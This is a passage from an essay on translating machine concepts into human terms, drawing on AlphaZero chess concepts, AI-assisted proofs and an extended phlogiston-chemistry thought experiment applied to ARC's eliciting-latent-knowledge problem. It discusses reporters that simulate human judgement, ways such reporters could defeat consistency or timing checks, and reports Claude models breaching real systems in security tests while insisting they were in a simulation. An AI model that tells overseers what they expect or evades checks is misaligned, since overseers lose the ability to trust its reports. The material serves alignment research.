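The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did worse on 2 and stayed the same on 3. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it was so small. The puzzles at the two stages may have differed in difficulty, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely for players at this level, who look for unusual ideas all the time. But while Schut and colleagues had compared the early versions of AlphaZero with a group trained on random positions, the grandmasters' test had no such comparison group. The improvement shows that the players learned something from AlphaZero, but it is less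 clear that they learned these particular concepts.

One puzzle gives an idea of one such concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero, playing White, first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly exposed. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which normally loses. Here White is better after the trade, but would be lost if Black's pawn had not advanced. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

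Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they say it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, this was close to what Kuhn called language learning, because the grandmaster could apply it to new cases before anyone could translate it.

### New words for machine concepts

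A concept without a name is hard to discuss. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models need shared new words, some for machine concepts that people should learn and others for human concepts that models should learn. (Kim also worked on the chess study.) A useful new word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative. A complete description of a network's calculations is too specific, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general.

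Using an existing word for a machine's concept can mislead people, because the concept may differ from the one the word usually names. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network, later known as the "sentiment neuron", that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a small *M* for "machine", as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has found yet. Chemists of 1750 and chemists today could easily misunderstand each other about "water" for the same reason.

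Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the new words' lists on examples of preferred answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Two of the words stood for human ideas about the length and variety of answers, and the model responded to both as intended. A third stood for the model's own idea of a good answer. A person can use this word in a request and learn about that idea from the responses. At first the word is much like the placeholders that Carey thinks children use, which have a role in sentences before the child knows what they mean.

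Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may always be able to replace a new word, but they think this would make communication too cumbersome. Somebody who had to describe a house every time could hardly go on to form "houseboat". They also doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. They think it may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen once machines surpass them. The results from You and colleagues do not settle whether it will widen, because they compare models with one another and not with people.

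People can have a word for a machine concept and still explain it incorrectly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for an explanation of a network. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, someone might explain the model's word for a good answer as "short and polite" and correctly predict which answers the model prefers. The model might still be tracking something else that usually goes with those qualities, and the explanation would then fail in unusual cases. ARC's human simulator passes its training tests in a similar way.

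Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

- The pattern carries information about the property.
- The network uses that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- The pattern can be wrong. If researchers insert it where it doesn't belong, the network behaves as if the property were present.

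Liu and colleagues' probes test only the first condition. Vafa and colleagues' extra training comes closer to testing the second, though it tests what the network can use for a new task rather than what it used for the original task.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

In mathematics, people can be certain of a machine's result without first understanding it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

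In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) ask what mathematicians had gained at that moment. The mathematicians could explain publicly why they accepted the theorem, which Hadari and Koberda call "knowledge". Explaining why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead was a separate task. Hadari and Koberda call the grasp of how the ideas fit together "understanding". They use "making sense" for the slower process of fitting new results into the rest of mathematics, which may itself change in the process.

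Shortening a proof can help people understand it, but a shorter proof may be no clearer. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines that had appeared on 25 November. At 40 lines to a page, that is 1,900 pages instead of 425,000, so a team of specialists could at least read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that understanding usually involves compression, but they point out that a compressed computer file isn't easier to understand than the original.

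A result can also be short and easy to check but hard to explain. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and is not zero, some polynomial map reverses the first one. In the example, the determinant is always 1, and (*x* − *y*², *y*) reverses the map. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. A mathematician can check a counterexample by showing that the determinant is constant and nonzero and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which no map could reverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this one is extremely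 quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. So checking it confirms that the conjecture is false but does not explain how anyone could have thought of the map.

Lean requires every new term in a proof to be defined in terms of earlier ones, so in principle a mathematician can trace even the strangest term back to familiar vocabulary. This guarantees a translation in the strict sense, but understanding it may take years. By contrast, the grandmasters in the chess study may have gained some understanding of AlphaZero's ideas without a translation. A reporter for the SmartVault would have neither advantage, because nobody can state "the diamond is still there" as a theorem for Lean to check, and there may be no puzzles with known answers from which a guard could learn the predictor's concepts.

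### Alien concepts and the hope that few of them matter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine's concept *alien* if people do not have it and, in effect, cannot translate it into concepts they do have. A concept that people could acquire with effort or a good explanation does not count. They also describe alien concepts as fundamentally incomprehensible to humans, which is a stronger condition. If Kuhn was right that people can learn concepts they cannot translate, a definition based on translation will include too many concepts. Incomprehensibility is the condition that matters for whether people can understand AI systems.

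Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that concepts AI systems have and people lack are rare or unimportant, which they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to a suitable class. In its weak form, people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. People might likewise be able to understand any comparable intelligence with enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the conjecture is true, and they leave the definition of the class to later work. But they think that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside networks, depends on at least the weak form.

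The chess study gives the weak form some support, because champions improved on most of the concepts they studied. But it can't show how common alien concepts are. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker network, and they looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in AlphaZero's internal space, so they would probably have missed an alien concept. The candidates they removed were not necessarily alien, since many may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position.

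The network that predicted orbits behaved as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample, so it may have had no single concept of force for anyone to learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit their conjecture to systems with explanatory knowledge, and they accept that some networks may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. This limit means the network is not a counterexample, but it also makes the conjecture less useful, because researchers would have to find out whether a network contains an explanation before they could expect to understand it.

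Some human concepts are probably less likely than others to be replaced by alien ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a short essay, argues that a more advanced system is unlikely to develop an alien concept of a dog once it can pick out dogs reliably, since there may be no better way to recognise them than by the features people use. Concepts in fundamental physics and mathematics are more likely to become alien, because people keep replacing theirs with more useful ones. The essay offers no experiments, but the distinction fits the history of science. It also suggests that "diamond" should remain a concept in most good models of the world, although the methods a thief might use to steal one may be harder to describe.

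Hadari and Koberda give a reason to doubt the strong form of the conjecture. They think a particular community may never be able to work out some ways of organising mathematical ideas, because of limits on how its members think, remember and cooperate. Nobody has shown that people face such a limit, but people who rely on an AI system will often have to act long before they could reach one. For example, a guard who asks about the diamond needs an answer the same night and can't spend ten years on the ideas behind it, as a mathematician can with a proof that a computer has already checked.

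## Answering a phlogiston chemist's questions from modern chemistry

A guard who needs an answer tonight has to get it in words he already knows. The history of chemistry lets us try this with a human as the better-informed party. Suppose Joseph Priestley can question a modern chemist, who plays the superhuman model and has to answer in Priestley's vocabulary. The chemistry is real, and Priestley did many of the experiments himself.

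Kitcher, as a historian, translated Priestley's chemistry into ours, but the modern chemist has the reverse task of explaining a better theory in Priestley's terms. She knows exactly which gas is in a jar but may have no word for it that Priestley would understand. A historian can also leave a term untranslated when nothing fits, but that is little help to someone who has to decide what to do with the jar.

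She could answer any of his questions in four ways:

- *Literally*, taking each word in the sense that Priestley's theory gave it.
- *By counterpart*, working out the answer for the modern counterpart of his term and then giving it in his own words.
- *By correction*, rejecting what the question takes for granted and teaching him a new term.
- *By simulation*, giving whatever Priestley would have concluded from the same evidence, as ARC's human simulator does.

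### Does this metal contain phlogiston?

Priestley's *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water* (1796) describes every metal as a compound of phlogiston and the metal's calx. Nobody isolated magnesium until 1808, four years after Priestley's death. If a modern chemist could hand him a strip of it, he would see it burn with a bright white flame and fizz in acid as it gave off hydrogen.

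If Priestley asks whether a magnesium strip contains phlogiston, the literal answer is "no", which is true but misleading. Phlogiston was supposed to be what makes things burn, so he would infer that the strip can't burn and might leave it by the hearth, where it could catch fire. He would also think magnesium was an exception, because a plain "no" about one metal suggests that others do contain phlogiston.

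For the counterpart answer, the chemist can use Schurz's match between being rich in phlogiston and readily giving up electrons. Magnesium gives up electrons very readily, so she tells Priestley that it is very rich in phlogiston. That is false about what the metal contains, but it leads him to expect both the flame and the gas. It stops helping once the strip is alight. Priestley might try to smother the flame with fixed air (carbon dioxide), which puts out a candle, but magnesium takes the oxygen out of carbon dioxide and goes on burning:

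2Mg + CO₂ → 2MgO + C.

A simulated answer would also be "yes", since Priestley thought all metals contained phlogiston. He could not tell from her answer which method she had used. The two methods would differ for gold, which holds its electrons very tightly. If electrons are treated as the counterpart of phlogiston, gold is poor in phlogiston, but Priestley would still have said that it contained some.

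A modern chemist would correct Priestley by saying that no metal contains phlogiston, and that a burning metal passes "electrons" to the oxygen it combines with. Priestley would understand the first claim at once, because Lavoisier's followers had been telling him so for years. He might reply to the second that he had always called these things phlogiston. To show him why that is wrong, the chemist would have to explain that the electrons stay in the calx, bound up with the oxygen, and that gold and oxygen contain electrons too, which would soon require several more new words.

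### Is the air in this jar more dephlogisticated than common air?

Suppose Priestley fills a jar with oxygen by heating mercury calx and asks whether it contains less phlogiston than other air. The literal answer is "no", because no air contains phlogiston. The answer would also be "no" for a jar of common air, or for a jar of nitrogen, which would kill a mouse, so he learns nothing about this jar from it.

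"More dephlogisticated" corresponds to "containing more free oxygen", so the answer is "yes". The jar holds about 4.8 times as much free oxygen as the same volume of common air. Priestley first estimated that the new air was "between four and five times as good" in his 1775 account, which Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints with modern notes.

He measured goodness with nitrous air, now called nitric oxide, which combines with oxygen to form a red gas that dissolves in water. Two measures of common air contain about 0.4 of a measure of oxygen, which uses up 0.8 of nitrous air. If he adds one measure of nitrous air to the two of common air, 1.2 of the three measures disappear and 1.8 remain. If he adds it to two measures of pure oxygen instead, it uses up half a measure of oxygen and 1.5 measures remain. Those results are fairly similar, and at first they misled him. He saw how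 good the new air was only when he kept adding nitrous air and it kept disappearing.

A simulated answer would therefore have changed with the date. In August 1774 Priestley knew of another air that made a candle flare and was unfit to breathe, so he assumed the new one was unfit too. On 1 March 1775, after his first test with nitrous air, he concluded it was as good as common air. Later that month he decided it was several times better. The gas was the same throughout, so the counterpart answer would have been the same each time.

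The air that had made Priestley wary is now called nitrous oxide. It makes a candle flare because the heat of the flame releases its oxygen, but an animal can't breathe it. Priestley nevertheless came to call it "dephlogisticated nitrous air". A modern chemist could translate "more dephlogisticated" as "makes a candle burn more strongly" or as "contains more free oxygen". Both translations give the right answer for oxygen and common air, but for nitrous oxide the first gives "yes" and the second gives "no". A chemist who relied on the first to decide whether a mouse could breathe the gas would kill the mouse.

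### Are these two inflammable airs the same?

Priestley's third question concerns two jars of gas that burns. He filled one by dissolving iron in acid, and the other by heating charcoal with iron scale, the black flakes that come off hot iron. (He called the scale finery cinder, though Priestley's *Observations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston, and the Decomposition of Water* (1797) mentions that local physicians got it from blacksmiths as "scales of iron".) In modern terms, the reactions are

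Fe + H₂SO₄ → FeSO₄ + H₂

Fe₃O₄ + 4C → 3Fe + 4CO.

The first jar holds hydrogen and the second carbon monoxide.

Priestley used the second reaction as an argument for phlogiston. On Lavoisier's theory, inflammable air was hydrogen, which had to come from water. But Priestley heated scale and charcoal separately until neither gave off any more air or vapour, then heated them together and still got plenty of inflammable air. He thought the scale contained water, which combined with phlogiston from the charcoal.

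This objection was good as long as everyone took the gas to be hydrogen. Priestley, in *A Reply to Mr. Cruikshank's Observations in Defence of the New System* (1802), lists the answers he had received. The French chemist Claude-Louis Berthollet thought some water had stayed in the charcoal, and James Woodhouse of the University of Pennsylvania agreed with Priestley that the water was in the scale. William Cruickshank, a Scottish military surgeon and chemist, argued that the reaction needed no water. The Science Museum Group's *Cruickshank, William* credits him with identifying carbon monoxide as a compound of carbon and oxygen, which he did around 1801.

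Priestley was not persuaded. Cruickshank thought that the carbon and oxygen first formed fixed air, which the hot calx then broke down by taking oxygen from it. Priestley objected that the oxygen could hardly leave the calx and go back into it when the iron ended up as pure metal. This was a fair criticism of Cruickshank's explanation, though Cruickshank was right about the gas. In the modern account, the oxygen leaves the iron and stays with the carbon. Priestley also pointed out that Cruickshank had departed from Lavoisier, for whom carbon and oxygen could form only fixed air. Even Lavoisier's better theory therefore needed a new concept, a second compound of carbon and oxygen, before anyone could answer the question correctly.

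When Priestley burned the gas from scale and charcoal, he got fixed air weighing much more than the gas itself. Modern chemistry predicts this, because the gas was carbon monoxide, and 28 grams of it combine with 16 grams of oxygen to make 44 grams of carbon dioxide, or fixed air. Pure hydrogen makes only water when it burns, so his own result already showed a difference between the two gases. But Priestley still grouped the gases together in *Additional Remarks on Mr. Cruikshank's Experiments on Finery Cinder and Charcoal* (1803). He was willing to grant that their weights differed, but wrote that "they are all inflammable" and have an affinity for oxygen.

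The difference between hydrogen and carbon monoxide matters when someone breathes them. Hydrogen can suffocate a person, mainly by taking the place of oxygen. According to *Medical and Physical Intelligence* (1802), animals in pure hydrogen suffocated slowly. Carbon monoxide poisons the blood, and air containing 1% of it can kill a person within minutes. Witter (1814), in *Collectanea Medica*, describes taking three or four deep breaths of it in a Dublin laboratory. He collapsed and was unconscious for nearly half an hour, until bystanders revived him by forcing oxygen into his lungs.

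The literal answer to whether the two airs are the same is "no". Priestley would probably not take it as a warning, because he already distinguished "heavy" from "light" inflammable air and would think the modern chemist was talking about weight. The answer by counterpart is "yes", since both gases burn and both can turn a calx back into metal. This answer is right about what phlogiston theory explained well, but it could kill him. Only the correction protects him, because it gives the second gas its own name and adds that it is poisonous.

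### The twelve answers compared

In the table, an answer counts as safe if Priestley could rely on it when storing the metal, putting a mouse in the jar of oxygen, or letting some of the second inflammable air escape into his laboratory.

| Question | Method | Answer | True? | Misleading? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | Literal | No. | Yes | Yes, he would think it cannot burn | No |
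| Metal | Counterpart | Yes, it is very rich in phlogiston. | Only of how it reacts | Yes, about what it contains | Yes, until it catches fire |
| Metal | Correction | No metal contains phlogiston, but this one readily gives up "electrons" and burns fiercely. | Yes | Not once he has learned the term | Yes |
| Metal | Simulation | Yes, like every metal. | No | Yes | Yes, by luck |
| Jar | Literal | No. | Yes | Yes, he would think it no better than common air | Yes, but only because this jar holds oxygen |
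| Jar | Counterpart | Yes, nearly five times as good. | Only of the oxygen | Yes, about the cause | Yes |
| Jar | Correction | No air contains phlogiston. This is "oxygen", the part of common air that animals and fires use up. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jar | Simulation | Unfit to breathe (1774); several times better than common air (late March 1775). | Only the later answer, and only of the oxygen | Yes | Yes, but in 1774 he would not have used it |
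| Two airs | Literal | No. | Yes | Yes, he would think of weight | No |
| Two airs | Counterpart | Yes, both are rich in phlogiston. | Only of how they burn and revive calces | Yes | No |
| Two airs | Correction | No, the second is "carbonic oxide", and a few breaths of it can kill. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two airs | Simulation | Yes, though one is heavier. | No | Yes | No |

All three literal answers are true, but two are unsafe and the third is safe only because of what happens to be in the jar. A test that checked only whether each answer was true would give the literal method a perfect score. But Priestley would use the old theory to draw inferences from the answers, and he would act on those inferences.

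Correction works best in every case, but it depends on his accepting the new term. The real Priestley knew the new chemists' vocabulary. He wrote in 1796 that everyone was now under the necessity of learning it, "though not of using it", and he refused to adopt names that rested on principles he thought unproven. So even if he understood a correction, he would also need some reason to trust the chemist, or an experiment he could do himself, such as burning both gases and testing the products with limewater, which fixed air turns cloudy.

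### Will a mouse live in this jar?

Priestley could avoid the trouble with "dephlogisticated" by asking whether a mouse will live in the jar. He and the modern chemist mean the same thing by "mouse", "live" and "jar", so she can answer literally.

Priestley tried this experiment in March 1775. He expected a full-grown mouse to last about a quarter of an hour in two ounce-measures of common air. In the new air, one lasted half an hour and looked dead when he took it out, but it was only very cold and revived when he held it near the fire. A second mouse lived for three-quarters of an hour in slightly less air, and Priestley suspected that cold, not the air, had killed it. He also knew that one mouse might last twice as long as another. So the question still has to specify a time and a temperature, and the best answer may be a probability, but none of this requires a theory of air.

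ARC restricts its project to answering unambiguous questions like this one, a task Christiano and colleagues call "narrow" elicitation. The question must already mean something to the person asking, so the model does not have to explain new concepts. By this standard, the question about the mouse is a fair test, but the question about phlogiston in the metal is too ambiguous, like ARC's question about miasma.

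They think narrow answers might be enough to use powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they will be alive, healthy and free to go on learning, they can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. They argue that in a future that is going well, it should be clear whether people are safe, so a model that can't settle borderline cases may still be good enough.

Such a question could protect Priestley from a danger that his own test misses. Suppose carbon monoxide has leaked into his laboratory until it makes up 1% of the air. When he tests the air with nitrous air, as before, two measures of it contain 0.396 of oxygen instead of 0.4, so about 1.81 measures remain instead of 1.80. He would hardly notice the difference and would conclude that the air was as good as ever. A simulated answer would repeat his mistake. But if he asked, "Will I be well if I work in this room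 for an hour?", an honest modern chemist would say no, and Priestley could leave even if he had never heard of carbon monoxide.

When it is unclear what to call a thing, ARC also suggests asking how it came about. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry, but they can still ask whether somebody picked it from a plant. Similarly, Priestley and the chemist can both speak of "the air from iron scale and charcoal" without agreeing on what it is. She can tell him that this air is deadly and that the air from iron and acid is much less so, so that he can label the jars.

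The drawback is that the chemist learns about only one jar at a time. If he knows only that the mouse will die, he can't work out what will happen with another fuel or a larger room, as he could if he understood the gas. He also has to think of the right question. A general question about his health covers dangers he has never imagined, but it would not have led him to discover carbon monoxide. Christiano and colleagues accept a similar limit, since people might need new concepts to judge, for example, whether some alien form of life matters morally.

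### Matching the answer to the word

When a question can't avoid theoretical words, the best kind of answer depends on what has happened to them. A counterpart is a useful short cut while the question stays within the old theory's domain of success. A simulated answer suits only questions about Priestley himself, such as what he is likely to write in his next pamphlet. Otherwise, the chemist, or a reporter in her position, could treat the main kinds of conceptual change as follows:

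- A dropped word, such as "phlogiston", needs a correction, along with a prediction that the asker can use before learning the new theory: "No metal contains phlogiston, but keep this one away from the fire."
- A split word, such as the Florentines' "heat", needs a correction that separates the two meanings, unless both give the same answer: "The melting ice is taking in a great deal of heat, but it isn't getting any hotter."
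- A multiplied word, such as "species", needs a literal answer under whichever definition serves the asker's purpose: "These two bears could have cubs together, so put them in separate enclosures if you don't want any."
- An uninterpreted term, such as the quantum state of a neutron, needs a literal answer about what instruments will show, and an admission that the rest is disputed: "A detector on the upper path will click for 36% of the neutrons, but physicists disagree about where each one is when there is no detector."

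## How far scientific revolutions resemble the gap between people and machines

The modern chemist could answer Priestley because she had learned a theory that people wrote down for other people to study. What a trained network knows may not take that form. Christiano and colleagues use deep changes in physics as their central picture of an ontology mismatch, but they add in a footnote that a mismatch of this kind would probably be one of the easier ones to deal with. Scientists are good at tracking how the things in an old physics arise from the things in a new one, so people might find the new theory more cheaply than a training run would. A suitable penalty during training would also probably pick out the correct translation. (Elsewhere they use layers of physics to show how a penalty on complexity could fail, but only as a worst case.)

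### Messy mismatches

Christiano and colleagues worry far more about what they call messy mismatches, in which the model's concepts would be neither finer nor coarser than ours. Atoms, by contrast, are finer-grained than diamonds, and a trend in public opinion is coarser-grained than one person's belief. A messy model might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no levels. They say they lack the language to describe such a model. They also find it plausible that AI systems think mostly in human concepts, but say that nobody knows enough to be confident.

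The historical cases are a poor guide here because each ended with a theory that people could state. Field could compare Newton's "mass" with rest mass and relativistic mass because physicists have a formula for each. The network that fitted a different law of gravity to every sample may be a small example of a model that provides no such theory.

People have untidy knowledge of this sort too, though more often in crafts than in theories. A potter may judge a kiln by its glow, its smoke and the hours since she lit it, but be unable to say how she combines them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) cites Michael Polanyi's view that science also involves skills nobody can fully write down. The potter can still tell an apprentice whether the pots will crack, so a model with messy concepts might also be able to answer narrow questions in ordinary words. But the potter learned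 the word "crack" from other people and has no reason to tell the apprentice what he would have guessed instead of what she thinks, and neither of these conditions is guaranteed for a trained model.

### Whether people could catch up

If a thief exploits physics that nobody understands, people can't label the case correctly, so ARC considered ways to improve people's understanding. One is to have AI assistants help them do science, in a broad sense that includes reading, arguing and running experiments. To keep the assistants honest, trainers would use only tasks that people can repeatedly split until a person can check each part. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works.

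Christiano and colleagues object that there is no obvious reason why science and gradient descent should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. In science, people make changes that they understand, whereas nobody has to understand the adjustments that gradient descent makes to a network. The researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more resources than training a model without safeguards. Within that limit, people might learn only part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulated these better-informed people would pass every test, then fail when an attack relied on something they had not learned.

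Nobody has established that this gap in required resources exists. Someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, though Christiano and colleagues don't see how. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* gives a reason to spend more resources on explanations if necessary. Until people can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable, they need checks that don't rely wholly on those systems, and these checks require people who understand the subject.

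People could avoid this disadvantage by adopting the best model that gradient descent finds, but that model may contain no variable for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues see some hope even then. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, along with a display on which we can watch ourselves walking around. Civilisation might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules. With the program running in front of us, we might need only a few years to match its parts to everyday things, and the right match might "click into place" once we saw it.

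Kuhn had a similar feeling that everything fit when he realised what Aristotle's word for "motion" covered. But people can be just as sure of a wrong match, as Priestley was when he took his lead experiment to show that inflammable air was phlogiston. Christiano and colleagues want more than this feeling. They want to explain how people could recognise a correct match in any model. Until someone can explain that, people have a model that predicts well but no way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator.

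### Theories that people made for one another

Einstein had studied Newton's mechanics, and Lavoisier knew the phlogiston theory well. Both had to persuade colleagues trained in the old theory, so they had reason to explain where it went wrong and why it had seemed to work. Early supporters of a new theory were therefore usually bilingual in Kuhn's sense and wanted to teach. A predictor trained on camera footage does not have to persuade anyone. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that philosophers such as Kuhn could treat discovery and understanding as a single practice because human discovery required human understanding. If machines make the discoveries, somebody still has to put them into terms that scientists recognise.

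A language model is better placed than the SmartVault's predictor to translate its beliefs into human terms, because it was trained on both old and new theories and can explain one in terms of the other. This is encouraging for what the model learned from books, but less so for what it learns by trial and error in later training, because there may be no textbook that covers it.

The record of scientific revolutions is also a biased sample, because it includes only theories that people could learn well enough to adopt. It would look the same whether unlearnable theories were rare or common, so past success is no evidence that people will always catch up. It does show that people can learn ideas their predecessors would have found absurd, so a concept that looks hopeless at first may still be learnable. AlphaZero's chess concepts avoid part of this bias, since no person had to invent them,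 but the researchers kept only those they could teach.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more optimistically that good concepts are easy to align across minds. It notes that people on different continents, with different languages and customs, form concepts for the same stable regularities. But those people have much the same senses and brains, so their agreement is weaker evidence about a network's concepts.

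Past changes were also slow. Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 and was still defending phlogiston in 1803. Copernicus published his system in 1543, 144 years before Newton's *Principia* explained why planets move as they do. AI developers can replace a model within months, perhaps before anyone has worked out its concepts. Much of the historical delay, however, came from finding the theory, gathering evidence and winning over opponents. A student today can learn the basics of Newton's mechanics in a year. Christiano and colleagues want to know that a team could study a model in this way in principle, because a procedure for recognising the right match might help them train a reporter. They do not expect people to have time to do this for each model.

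### Answers that please the judges

Newton's equations predict the same eclipse regardless of who checks the answer. People train a reporter, however, by rewarding the answers they judge correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this reliance on human judgment matters even when the judges make no mistakes during training.

Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of temperature, rain and wind, but none of sunshine. If someone asks whether the sun was shining, the developers can reward the system only for agreeing with what they infer from those measurements. An honest system would report its own belief about the sun, while another system might report whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are always right in training, both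 systems can get perfect scores, like ARC's two reporters, so training based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system.

In the proof, the person and the system share a set of named variables, and a question names one of them. The problem remains even though there is no ontology mismatch. Similarly, the modern chemist could have known Priestley's language perfectly and still told him what he expected to hear. The theorem rules out certainty, but training might still produce honest systems most of the time, and the result does not cover methods that look inside the system.

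Scientists too have to convince judges, such as referees and colleagues, but they can often also check their theories against nature. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. A guard who asks a machine about the diamond may have no similar way to check the answer.

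### Learning from human text

Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they start much closer to us than a network trained on raw measurements would. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a large but incomplete overlap between the concepts of people and language models. They expect gaps because training also creates intermediate steps that help with prediction, and nothing forces each of these steps to match a human concept. In one of their examples, all of which are hypothetical, a model treats a certain cadence in Bach as more like a strategy of proof than like another passage of music.

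Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument. If a network has *N* possible internal states, there are 2ᴺ ways to pick out some of them, far more than people could describe briefly. The researchers acknowledge that most of these groupings are arbitrary and play no part in the network's computation. The count does not show that any real model has an untranslatable concept. There are 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, ways to pick out some of the cards in a pack, yet card players need only suits, ranks and a few combinations.

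Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts when there is so much room for strange ones, and compare this to Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of aliens. They answer that researchers mostly look for concepts they can already name. A probe for truthfulness, for example, needs statements that somebody has labelled true or false. This selection effect is much like the one in the history of science, and it makes the familiar results weaker evidence than they seem.

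The overlap may also shrink. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who took agents that had learned to communicate in human language and trained them further on a shared task. The agents' language drifted from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. Human text has another drawback for ARC's purposes. A model trained on a great deal of it is good at predicting what people would say, which helps a direct translator find the right words but also gives a human simulator much of what it needs.

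### Reading and altering a model

Historians cannot question Priestley, or change one of his beliefs to see which others would change. Researchers with access to a network can run it on thousands of slightly different inputs, switch off parts of it, and ask it the same question in a hundred ways. This access is probably the best reason to think the historical record makes translating machine beliefs look harder than it will be.

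ARC considered two ways to use this access. One relies on the order in which the predictor computes things. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor works out last, whereas a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. So trainers could penalise reporters for relying on late results. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and decides afterwards whether to steal it. This settles what the guard will believe before the diamond's fate is settled, so a reporter under pressure to answer early might say the diamond is safe.

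The other way is to compare answers across cases. If two break-ins are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could also learn to keep its answers consistent. These are worst cases, so they do not show that such checks would fail on the models people build.

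Having access to a concept also doesn't mean understanding it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers might locate a pattern in a network, measure it and alter it with predictable effects without being able to say what it represents. A safety team could still use such a pattern as a warning sign before anyone had a word for it.

Asking the model directly also has limits. Pierucci and colleagues describe security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models reached real computer systems through a faulty set-up, although they had been told they were in a simulation. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence to the contrary. Making the truth clearer did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. The difficulty of knowing what Claude believed did not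 come from translation, since "simulation" is an ordinary human concept.

### Concepts that change with what people value

ARC hoped to ask models only factual questions, so that people could apply their own values to the answers. But people sometimes meet situations that their words don't clearly cover, and how they extend the words may depend on what they care about. For most of history, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors rarely had to decide which loss counted as death. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. It gave practical reasons, including the burden on families and hospitals and the need for transplant organs.

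Death could be defined as the loss of heartbeat and breathing or as the loss of brain function, and both criteria fitted the deaths recorded before ventilators. A reporter model trained on all those records could not have known which criterion people would adopt, even with more knowledge of physiology. So a model could learn present usage perfectly and still not know how people will use a word in future, or how they would want to use it.

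This problem is seldom so sharp in scientific revolutions. Chemists chose between phlogiston and oxygen mainly by asking which theory explained more, though they disagreed about what most needed explaining. The concept of species is a closer parallel, because the best way to classify organisms depends partly on what the classification is for.

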